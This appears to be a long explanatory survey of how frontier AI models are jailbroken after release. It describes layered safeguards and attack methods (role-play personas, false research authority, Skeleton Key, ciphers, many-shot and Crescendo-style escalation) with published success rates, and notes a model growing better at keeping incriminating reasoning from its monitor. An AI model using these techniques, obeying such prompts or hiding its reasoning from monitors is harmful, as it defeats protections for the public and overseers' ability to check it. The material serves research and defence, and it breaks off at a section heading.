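# Jailbreaking of frontier AI models after release: methods of attack, speed of discovery and use by malicious groups

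## What a jailbreak is and what safeguards surround a released model

A jailbreak is a technique by which a user gets an artificial intelligence (AI) model to give help that its developer tried to block. These models are large language models, which answer requests in ordinary language and, increasingly, carry out tasks such as writing and running software. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell internet access to the most capable ones at any given time, called frontier models. A model that can help a student with chemistry or an engineer with a faulty program can often also help someone make a poison or break into a company's network, so developers surround it with safeguards. They train it to refuse, add separate systems that block dangerous requests and answers, and set rules on who may use what. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* covers harmful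 actions as well as harmful information, which matters more now that models operate computers.

Developers do not always mean the same thing by "jailbreak". The robustness chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, uses the word for prompts that get around the model's own training to refuse, and OpenAI ran those tests with its other safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) counts any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards. A prompt that works on the model alone may not work on the finished product, so readers of test results need to know which one was tested.

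### Prompt injection, leaked instructions and stolen weights

People often confuse jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker, with prompt injection, in which the user is the victim. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read while working for the user, such as a web page or an email. For example, an assistant summarising someone's inbox might read an email telling it to forward their bank statements, and do so.

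These terms are not used consistently. OpenAI calls the inbox case "indirect" prompt injection. It uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override instructions from OpenAI or from the company that built a product on the model, for instance by getting a shoe shop's chatbot to write essays. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has classified jailbreaking as a form of direct prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, calls this a misclassification.

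A system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. Getting a model to recite it does not unlock dangerous help, and Anthropic, which publishes its own system prompts, does not try to prevent it. People still publicly confuse revealing a system prompt with jailbreaking a model. SecurityWeek reported that shortly after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken the model's restrictions and posted screenshots along with what was supposedly its system prompt. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the safeguards.

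Jailbreaking a model is different from stealing its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. A jailbreaker doesn't take the weights and works only through the inputs the service accepts. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's servers or most of its safeguards. Developers need ordinary computer security to prevent such theft, and OpenAI lists encryption, access controls and limits on what can leave its networks.

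### From persona prompts to layers

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks users were sharing prompts that told the model to play a character with no rules. The best known was DAN, short for "do anything now". The main safeguard then was refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline requests. Persona prompts exploited a conflict between this training and the model's training to follow instructions and play along. Developers retrained their models in response, and users then revised the characters in their prompts.

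ChatGPT launched with a separate filter for unsafe content. In 2025 leading developers added stronger safeguards, designed to withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company trained classifiers to check inputs and outputs against written rules, which cut the success rate of jailbreaks in its tests from 86% to 4.4%. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of frontier safeguards by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that Anthropic deployed such classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and that OpenAI put several layers of safeguards around ChatGPT Agent that July. By 2026 the leading systems also monitored the model's internal activity and gave vetted users separate access.

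### One request, layer by layer

Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks a hosted model, which runs on servers its developer controls, to write a program that encrypts a company's files so that they can demand a ransom. Anthropic lists ransomware among the uses its classifiers should always block. Anthropic and OpenAI arrange their layers of safeguards somewhat differently, but the request would reach them in roughly this order.

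Developers check accounts before a user submits any text, and they now offer the same model at more than one level of restriction. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and its twin Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of partners. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a successor that is likewise open only to vetted organisations. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (a program that demonstrates that a software flaw is usable in an attack), but 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for verified defenders. A would-be extortionist gets the restrictive level. But a check on an account cannot establish what its holder intends, or that the person using it is the one who passed the vetting. Even nationality can be hard to check. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign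 nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

Next an input classifier, usually a smaller AI system, examines the request. In the prompt-only design that Anthropic describes, it receives the same text as the main model but none of the answer. It should stop a request as blatant as this one, and on Fable 5 the user would then get a notice and a reply from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The same person might instead put the request in code, leave out the purpose, or ask for the program in pieces over twenty messages. Timm and colleagues warn that obfuscation and indirect phrasing often get past filters that examine text alone.

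Much security work is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A request to search code for weaknesses reads the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an attacker. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch.

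If the classifier lets the request through, the trained model may still refuse. Its input includes the whole conversation, so it can detect a purpose that no single message reveals. But it can't check the user's claims. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than another of its models, Opus 5. Refusal training alone can also fail badly. On one set of biology attacks, which OpenAI had built to beat its earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and the newer Astra refused 97.3%.

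Other systems can monitor a model while it works. Current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring it because it may reveal that the model is complying with a harmful request even when the visible answer is in code or another language. But this written reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence. OpenAI found Astra better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put anything incriminating there. The monitor that reads Astra's reasoning also mainly looks for the model departing from its user's wishes, rather than for malicious users. OpenAI also uses activation classifiers, which detect patterns in the model's internal computations. When a pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the reply while a second check examines the content, then resumes or stops it.

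An output classifier then examines the answer, so it can block finished ransomware even if the request was disguised. At OpenAI, a fast classifier first picks out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower model then sorts each reply into a threat category and blocks high-risk replies. An output classifier may miss an encoded answer or a fragment of a harmful program, such as a routine that encrypts files. Backup programs also use such routines, and a classifier that has only the reply cannot determine what the user will combine it with.

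The last layer is review after the model has replied, which can cover a longer span of use. OpenAI escalates accounts that pass certain risk thresholds to further review, which can end in tighter blocking or a ban. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after replying. On Fable 5 this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier judged potentially harmful, with false alarms in 1%. The 78% figure doesn't account for misuse that both overlook, but the method has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. This kind of review needs records, and in June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that it keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that run across many requests. Customers complained, and Anthropic's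 *Made with Fable 5.1* presents the later model as a step towards meeting their concerns. Review cannot stop an answer that has already been sent, and if someone splits a project among several accounts, each account's records show only part of it.

Stacking these layers helps when they miss different attacks. If two layers each miss one attack in ten, independently of each other, only one in a hundred gets past both. A second layer adds no protection against a disguise that fools both. For this reason, OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers. It is harder to know how well a whole stack works because, as *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out, current evaluations mostly test model-level safeguards and leave out parts such as access controls and monitoring after release.

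### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks vary greatly in how much blocked behavior they unlock. A minor one gets a model to do something that the safeguards block only out of caution. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. This suggests that the technique unlocked only behavior that was blocked as a precaution. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the US government at first considered the matter serious enough to restrict the model.

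A narrow harmful jailbreak gets a model to help with only one kind of dangerous task. For example, a certain wording might make a model write working exploits for one type of flaw but have no effect on requests for ransomware or for help in hiding an intrusion. An attacker would need another jailbreak for each of the other steps of the attack.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of its own tests, calls a universal jailbreak a reusable key. An example would be a fixed block of text that a user can paste above any question about biological weapons and that gets a usable answer to most of them. Definitions differ on how often the technique must work. An earlier Anthropic document requires it to work on the majority of questions within a domain. Timm and colleagues require success on at least 75% of 72 test requests in one of five domains. By June 2026 Anthropic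 was using a stricter definition, under which the user must be able to use the model as if it had no safeguards. A technique that works on 60% of requests meets the first definition but not the other two, so a report that testers found no universal jailbreak means little unless it states the threshold.

A jailbreak's breadth matters because most serious projects take many steps. OpenAI worries less about a single answer about biology that gets past one layer of safeguards, because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with problems along the way. This reasoning is weaker for cyberattacks, where one answer can be enough, because a previously unknown flaw in widely used software is valuable by itself.

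### What release changes

Before a model's release, the people attacking it are mostly the developer's staff and invited testers. Afterwards, anyone can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% after a hundred attempts and more than 99% after five hundred. Real attempts are not independent, because variations on a bad idea tend to fail together and an attacker who learns from each refusal gets better. Still, a safeguard that rarely fails on a single attempt offers limited protection against many. OpenAI accounts for this in one of its tests, where the model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it withstands all of them.

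Attackers also share what they find. Timm and colleagues took most of their 67 building blocks for jailbreaks from published research, code repositories, forums and chat servers. They adapted them instead of copying them because developers patch prompts that circulate widely, but the underlying idea usually still works after the exact wording is blocked. Attackers can also switch to another model when one refuses. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for each of the two models with the weakest safeguards in its main comparison, and none for the two with the strongest. Strong safeguards on one model therefore protect the public only to the extent that rival models are also well safeguarded or are less capable.

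The developer of a hosted model can give its testers access to the chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot see. It can also watch traffic for the repeated failures that a search for a jailbreak tends to produce, and change the safeguards for every user at once. Within three weeks of Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. A developer can also narrow its safeguards after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched with a very broad biology classifier so that it could release the model while it worked on a more precise one. Anthropic does not expect to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them slow and costly enough to find that it can step in before anyone uses them at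 scale. This works best against attackers whose activity is easy to detect. Someone who buys a working method and uses it twice leaves little to notice, and a developer does not ordinarily see the attempts that the same person made on a competitor's model.

### Hosted and open-weight access

All of these advantages depend on the developer's control of the service. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own or rented machines. Users need no account, the developer cannot monitor their traffic, and no classifier screens it unless they install one. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but whoever runs it can retrain it or, as Timm and colleagues note, interfere with the computation directly. If someone finds a weakness, the developer can publish a better version but cannot recall or repair the copies people already have. A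 company that offers an open-weight model as an online service can add every layer described above, but an attacker can avoid them all by running a private copy.

FAR.AI's researchers used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, to write most of the hundreds of harmful requests they needed to test the hosted models. They used three other open-weight models to rate the more technical requests, because the proprietary models frequently refused.

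## Disguising the request: role-play, false authority, encodings and images

Many jailbreaks change only the appearance of a harmful request. The user sets it in a story, gives a respectable reason for it, encodes it or writes it in a picture. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that this works because refusal training has two weaknesses, called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Later research has widely adopted this explanation.

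### Two weaknesses of refusal training

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to predict how text continues, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but a jailbreaker looks for a prompt that makes refusal conflict with the other two. For example, a user making a harmful request might ask the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Training discourages models from rejecting harmless instructions like this one. The model writes its answer one small piece at a time, and in the text it learned from, a refusal rarely comes right after enthusiastic agreement, so once it has written the opening, it tends to go on and answer the request.

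Mismatched generalisation arises because a model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training. A model may learn from examples on the web to read Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. If nobody has trained it to refuse harmful requests in Base64, it may follow one that it would have refused in English.

Wei and colleagues designed attacks from both ideas, added popular prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website, and tried 30 methods on three models that were then current. Their main test set had 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, so the developers had already trained against requests of this kind. The researchers labelled the answers by hand. The table gives the share of the 32 requests that each model answered.

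| Disguise | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| A popular role-play prompt | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The team then tried its three best attacks on 317 new requests. At least one of the three worked for 96% of the requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

They also tested whether the content of an attack mattered or any extra text would work. GPT-4 answered seven of the 32 requests when told to begin with eager agreement, but only two when told to begin with a neutral greeting. It answered eight when given rules that excluded the usual language of refusal, and none when those rules were reversed. These numbers are small, but the differences are in the direction the theory predicts. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking its accuracy, and they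 could not look inside the models, so their evidence for the two causes was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and the exact reasons for failure as poorly understood.

All three models are now obsolete and their success rates are only of historical interest, but the argument about scale remains more relevant. GPT-3.5 Turbo was nearly immune to Base64 attacks because it could not read the encoding, while GPT-4 could and was therefore vulnerable. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not fix mismatched generalisation and might make it worse, since each new ability needs its own safety training. They did not expect scale to fix competing objectives either. The published training method behind GPT-4's predecessors penalised a model for moving too far from its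 original behaviour, even during safety training, which built in some trade-off between refusing and continuing the text.

### Persona and fiction

In a role-play jailbreak, the attacker asks the model to play a character or write a scene for which the harmful answer would be natural. The attacker aims to defeat refusal training by exploiting competing objectives, since developers also want their models to be able to play a part.

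Role-play often leaves the harmful request in plain view. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) examined how open-weight models from three families process such requests. The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, put both into the same role-play, and compared the model's internal activity. The difference between harmful and harmless stayed strong while the model processed the request but weakened just before the answer began. When the researchers edited the model's internal state at that later point to undo the effect of the role-play, refusals returned. These models still registered the harm, then, but role-play weakened the link between registering it and refusing, which is roughly what competing objectives would predict. The largest commercial models may work differently, and outsiders cannot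 run this test on them.

Chowdhury and colleagues also split their role-plays into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. A part that had little effect by itself could have a large effect when combined with the others. A filter that searches for a single element, such as an invented character, could therefore miss a prompt that works through the combination.

Role-play still works on many open-weight models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them with 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then in disguise, each in a single message. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. Role-play and ready-made templates were among the most successful disguises. The rise was steepest for some requests that models normally refuse, such as those about violent crime, where unsafe answers went from 1.6% to 16.7%. However, three of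 the larger models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe answers to the disguised requests than to the plain ones. They may have detected the disguise or failed to understand the prompt. The percentages are rough because the automated judge flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the harmful ones.

Developers can train a model specifically against role-play, as Anthropic apparently did with Claude v1.3. That model refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, but it also refused a harmless request with the same role-play framing. A more precise defence is a separate classifier that examines the answer, since a poison recipe is just as dangerous when a fictional character recites it. Classifiers can also be attacked. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, tested 25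 harmful biology prompts against the company's deployed classifier. One attack, which planted instructions for the classifier itself, got 84% of the prompts through on two of the three models tested.

### False authority and research purposes

A user can also claim to be someone entitled to the answer, such as a doctor, a security tester or a safety researcher. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classes claims of research or educational purpose under competing objectives, because they strengthen the case for being helpful. Such claims mainly target refusal training, but they can also affect an input classifier that takes the stated purpose into account.

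Microsoft disclosed a well-known example in June 2024, in *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*. Over several messages, the attacker described a false research setting and persuaded the model to replace its refusals with warnings. The attacker could then ask for forbidden material directly. In tests that April and May, seven models from six companies, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini Pro, complied fully on subjects that included explosives and biological weapons. GPT-4 mostly resisted, except when the attacker put the new rules in the system prompt, which users of most products cannot edit. This suggests that training a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's helps it resist the attack.

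Microsoft told the affected companies about the attack before publishing it and added detection of it to its own filters. It also recommended filtering outputs and monitoring for abuse with a separate AI system, which instructions addressed to the model would not affect.

Current models vary widely in how often a plausible story gets them to answer a harmful request. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) had an AI system rewrite 7,826 harmful requests using human persuasion techniques, including appeals to authority and hypothetical cases. Each request got one attempt, with no chance to learn from a refusal. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges, from different companies, rated the answer harmful. The method succeeded on 3.0% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, 0.4% against Fable 5 and 7.6% against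 the newer Fable 5.1.

Fable 5 often returned nothing, which could explain part of its advantage. But among the persuasive prompts that each model did answer, the success rate was still only 0.7% for Fable 5, compared with 9.5% for Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The study also did not model output filters or monitoring, which would lower the rates in practice. Persuasion worked on Fable 5.1 for 15.7% of requests about fraud and other crime, but for only 1.2% of those about cybersecurity.

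### Why a false context is hard to detect

Franco links Fable 5.1's weak spots to requests with a plausible professional setting, such as a compliance team modelling fraud or a researcher studying coercion. These subjects are dual-use, so honest and dishonest users can send exactly the same words, as with requests to find flaws in code.

Even where liars and honest users write a little differently, a detector can stop more honest users than liars because honest users are far more common. Suppose that 10,000 people ask for help in analysing a scam and ten of them mean to run it. A detector that catches 90% of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will stop nine criminals and about 500 honest users. A developer that finds this unacceptable will adjust the detector to flag fewer people, and some of the nine will get through.

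The answers are dual use as well. Franco read a random sample of successful attacks on Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth of the answers opened with a refusal, a caution or an educational remark. The model then gave the requested content anyway, for instance by listing manipulation techniques as things to watch out for. Such a list can also serve as instructions, so a classifier has to assess how much the content would help someone do harm rather than rely on its tone.

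Developers can reduce their dependence on the user's story in a few ways. They can block the most dangerous content whatever reason the user gives, which is practical for help with making a biological weapon but not for questions about fraud. They can limit the most sensitive help to vetted users. They can also check whether the rest of the conversation fits the user's claim, though a careful liar will keep the two consistent. If someone says they are testing their own company's defences and then asks about a hospital's network, their claim is less likely to be true.

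### Research framing in 2026

More than two years after Skeleton Key, false research purposes still form part of successful attacks. In November 2026, He and Li (2026), in *For Research Purpose Only*, reported a jailbreak that presents itself as work on AI safety. They tested it on 130 requests from two standard collections of harmful tasks, with automated judges scoring the answers. The version that worked best overall had these average success rates:

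| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 76.5% |

Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are open-weight models from China, and the other three are commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. For comparison, the researchers ran an established automated attack on a reduced budget, and it averaged between 6% and 22% on the same five models.

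Mentioning research is not enough to jailbreak a model reliably. When He and Li kept the research framing but removed most of the other steps, the success rate on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell to between 0% and 4%. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it was between 6% and 32%, depending on the variant and the judge. The high rates in the table come from combining a believable purpose with other techniques, and the same model can resist each of these much better when they are used separately.

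The main tests date from May 2026. After telling the developers about the attack, He and Li tried it on a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it succeeded on 36% to 41% of requests. That is about half the rate on the older model but far above the rates for the other attacks they tried, which succeeded on no more than 4%. The scoring is less exact than these percentages make it look. For another version of the attack on the same model, one judge counted 8% of 50 answers as harmful and another counted 50%.

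### Documents and code

A user can ask for a document that would contain the answer, such as an encyclopedia article, a data file or part of a computer program, instead of asking the question directly. This exploits both weaknesses of refusal training. A model tends strongly to continue a document in the style in which it began, and its safety training may have included few harmful requests in that format. The attack also targets any output filter tuned to ordinary prose.

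In 2023, disguising a harmful request to GPT-4 as a request for an encyclopedia article worked 38% of the time, and using a prompt in JSON, a common format for structured data, worked 53% of the time. Neither worked on Claude v1.3. By 2026, role-play and structured formats were among the most successful disguises that Maple and colleagues tried on open-weight models. But such disguises almost always fail on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, at least when the attacker does not adapt them.

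The natural defence is to judge an answer by what a reader could take from it, whatever its format. Maple and colleagues do this in their scoring rules. They rate whether an answer makes the harmful act seem acceptable separately from whether it gives practical help, and they score stories, tables and code in the same way. Code remains harder to judge, because a fragment of a harmful program can look harmless on its own.

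### Ciphers and rare languages

A user can also encode the request and ask for the answer in the same code. This is the clearest case of mismatched generalisation. It targets classifiers as well as refusal training. Classifiers are often smaller than the model they protect, and if the model can decode a message but its classifier can't, the classifier has nothing recognisable to block. Wei and colleagues therefore argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety systems should be as sophisticated as the model.

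They also predicted that later models would learn codes that GPT-4 could not handle reliably. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern across Anthropic's models when they tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. Attackers can therefore use more codes against a more capable model.

Most of these disguises no longer get past a strong classifier. In the same test with 25 biology prompts, most of the 28 jailbreaks were blocked almost every time. The more complex ciphers got 52% to 92% of prompts through, but they reduced the models' accuracy by about a third on a set of science examinations, which the researchers used as a stand-in for dangerous work. Decoding takes up much of a model's effort, and any decoding error damages the answer. Developers cannot count on this penalty, because it shrinks as models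 improve.

A classifier that examines the request and the answer together has two chances to spot the subject, and both improve if the developer decodes the text first. Biologists rarely use a home-made cipher when writing to an assistant, so a developer can also treat the cipher as a reason to review the account.

Attackers can exploit the same gap in safety training by using rare languages, but these are harder to treat as suspicious. People who speak a language with few examples in the safety data are ordinary customers, and blocking them would be unfair and bad for business, so the developer has to extend its safety training and classifiers to each language. Wei and colleagues listed translation as a possible disguise but reported no success rate for it. They noted that developers had described safety training as carrying over between languages, but thought the success of Base64 was a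 reason for caution about how far it does.

### Text in images

Many current models can read the words in a photograph or screenshot, so an attacker can put some or all of a request in an image. A filter that checks only typed text will miss that part, and the model may have had less safety training on requests in this form. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of attacks on models that accept both text and images, attributes these attacks to the same two causes that Wei and colleagues proposed for text. Putting words in an image mainly exploits mismatched generalisation, although an image can also contain a role-play or a false credential.

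Developers can extract the words from an image and run them through their text classifier, or train a classifier that handles images directly. They can also rely on the output classifier, since the answer is usually ordinary text whatever form the question took. It is hard to say how well these measures work on frontier models. The survey gives no success rates in its account of why such attacks work, and Maple and colleagues left images out of their 2026 benchmark.

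### Why the idea outlives the prompt

When a jailbreak becomes public, the developer can usually stop that prompt by blocking its exact wording or training the model on examples of it. But role-play is only one of many ways to make a model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to refuse, and the patch may cover only prompts similar to the original. Even thorough patching left Claude v1.3 vulnerable. It refused all the role-play attacks in the 2023 study, but each of the 32 harmful requests got through in some other disguise.

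He and Li tested this by having an AI coding assistant write five new versions of their attack from a general description, each worded differently. According to one of the judges, these succeeded on average on 72% to 75% of requests to the three commercial models, although results varied more between versions than between repeated runs of the original. Changing the research topic also made little difference. The obvious countermeasures helped only partly. Having the model paraphrase suspicious material before acting on it cut the success rate on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 86% to 52%. A filter for text the model would have been unlikely to write was not much better than chance.

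One reason may be that prompts which look different to a person can have similar effects inside a model. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, found that families of jailbreaks with quite different wording produced substantially overlapping internal activity in a model. An attacker who rewrites a blocked prompt may therefore keep its effect on the model while changing everything a text filter would match. Kang and colleagues also used fewer examples to train a more robust model by choosing examples that covered different patterns of internal activity instead of different wording.

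Attackers can also combine techniques, as FAR.AI's researchers did with their catalogue of building blocks. Thirty techniques make 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three. Many would be useless, but a developer cannot train on them all. In the 2023 study, three simple methods each worked on 22% to 34% of requests to GPT-4, and combining them worked on 56%.

A defence may not carry over to the next model. Fable 5 resisted persuasion almost completely, but Fable 5.1 did not, even though it was the safer of the two on child-safety requests under a more elaborate attack. Developers therefore have to test each new release against attacks that earlier releases resisted.

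## Spreading the request over long prompts, conversations and separate tasks

A disguised request usually fits into one message, so a filter that can undo the disguise can examine the whole attack. Attackers can also spread a request out so that no single message clearly reveals the attack. They can put the request at the end of hundreds of misleading examples, build up to it gradually over a conversation, or split it into separate tasks that honest people also ask for.

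### Many-shot jailbreaking

A language model picks up patterns from its prompt. Given a few English sentences with French translations, it will translate the next one even if nobody asks it to. Researchers call this in-context learning, and many-shot jailbreaking uses it to get around refusal training. The attacker writes one long prompt containing an invented dialogue, in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and puts the real question at the end. Each invented exchange is a "shot". After a few shots the model still refuses, but after hundreds it tends to continue the pattern and answer the real question.

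The attack became practical when models began to accept long inputs. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) puts the usual limit at the start of 2023 at about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the length of a long essay. A year later some models accepted a million or more. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the technical paper on the same work, found that the attack failed completely on Claude 2.0 with five examples and worked consistently with 256. The effect grew so regularly that they could describe it with a power law:

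−E[log P(harmful answer | *n* examples)] = *C* × *n*⁻ᵅ + *K*

Here *n* is the number of examples, P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, and E is an average over many questions. The left side measures the model's resistance. It is zero when the harmful answer is certain and large when the answer is very unlikely. *C* sets how much resistance the examples can remove, and α sets how fast they remove it. *K* is any resistance that remains however many examples the attacker adds.

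In an invented example where *C* is 8, α is 0.5 and *K* is zero, quadrupling the number of examples halves the resistance. The probability of the harmful answer to a typical question rises from 0.03% with one example to 14% with 16 and 61% with 256. If safety training doubles *C*, the attacker needs 1,024 examples instead of 256 to reach 61%.

Anil and colleagues found roughly this when they tried to train models to resist the attack. Ordinary safety training and training on examples of the attack both raised *C* but left α almost unchanged. The attack still worked on the trained models, but it needed a longer prompt. To stop it at every prompt length, training would have to bring α close to zero or raise *K*, and none of the methods they tried did either.

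The likely reason is that the attack uses an ability that developers want. The same kind of curve fitted harmless tasks, such as answering trivia, so removing the weakness might also make the model worse at learning from harmless examples. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from examples and so needed fewer of them. The examples did not have to be about the attacker's real subject as long as they were varied, so an attacker doesn't need to know part of the answer already.

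Later results are mixed. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the power law again in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. *PANDAS* (2025), which also tested small models, found that adding more examples did not always make the attack more effective. The paper suggests that small models may make poor use of very long prompts, or that their developers had trained them against attacks of a particular length. All these models are now old, and the constants in the law would differ for a current one.

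Anil and colleagues had the most success when they changed the prompt instead of the model, placing a warning about jailbreaks before and after the user's text. Against attacks with 205 examples and requests involving deception, the warning cut the success rate from 61% to 2%, while putting examples of refusals in front of the prompt cut it only to 54%. They did not test how often the warning would make a model refuse harmless requests. A shorter input limit would prevent the attack, but customers pay for long inputs.

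### Gradual escalation

In an escalating jailbreak, the model writes most of the incriminating text. The attacker opens with a general question, then repeatedly asks for a little more about something in the last answer. By the end, the attacker's message may be just "expand on the second point", so a filter for user messages has nothing to block.

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, named this method Crescendo and tested why it works. They asked Llama 2 70B for a paragraph containing a swear word and estimated the chance that it would comply from the probable first word of its reply. After two lead-up questions, a final request that referred to the model's own answer had a 99.9% chance of success. Without the first lead-up question, the chance was 17.3%. When the final request named the word instead of referring to the earlier answer, the chance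 fell below 1%, even with both lead-up questions. The test covered one model and one very mild task, but it separates the effect of the model's own text from the effect of the subject. The mechanism resembles many-shot jailbreaking, except that the model generates the examples.

Russinovich and colleagues then automated the attack and ran it ten times on each of 50 harmful tasks. It succeeded in 56% of attempts on GPT-4 and 83% on Gemini Pro, and at least once on nearly every task. When the target model refused, the tool deleted the question from the conversation and tried another wording, so the refusal no longer appeared in the conversation. The company running the model can still keep a record of refusals, which is one reason to review accounts as well as conversations. When the researchers attacked Google's Gemini app by hand, the model produced forbidden text for all ten tasks, and an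 output filter caught two of them.

Echo Chamber is a more recent variant from the security company NeuralTrust. *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker plants harmless-looking hints, lets the model fill in what they imply, and then asks it to develop whichever of its own suggestions comes closest to the goal. On 12 tasks and seven models from OpenAI and Google, the attack succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 29% for Crescendo and 10% for the old DAN persona prompt, which never worked on the OpenAI models. Crescendo did better on fraud. With so few tasks, the ranking could easily change. Echo Chamber also worked when carried out by hand on several public chat systems, including Grok 4.

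Attacks spread over a conversation may succeed because of the conversation itself or because they get more tries. Alobaid and colleagues cite work showing that many of these attacks can fit into a single prompt, and other work arguing that some of their success comes from repeated sampling. However, *MultiBreak* (2026) compared conversations with single prompts written for the same harmful aims, at one attempt each, and found that the conversations succeeded more often. That comparison depends on how good the single prompts were.

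Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, give the best evidence that extra tries and lenient scoring explain a good part of the published numbers. They first ran five attacks on 159 harmful requests as their inventors had set them up, with up to 50 exchanges and each attack's own automated judge. Then they allowed every attack at most ten exchanges and counted a success only if three judges agreed. These are the success rates against GPT-5:

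| Attack | Original set-up | Equal limits, three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81% | 11% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71% | 8% |
| X-Teaming | 57% | 25% |
| ActorBreaker | 35% | 11% |
| Crescendo | 24% | 18% |

Crescendo was the second strongest attack, though it had looked like the weakest. Under the same strict rules it reached 67% on the older GPT-4o, so GPT-5 was a much harder target. But Zhang and colleagues combined the best parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming into an attack that beat both on 19 of 21 models. Crescendo and X-Teaming both base each message on the model's last answer, and this seems to matter more than having many prepared strategies.

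### Dividing a project into parts

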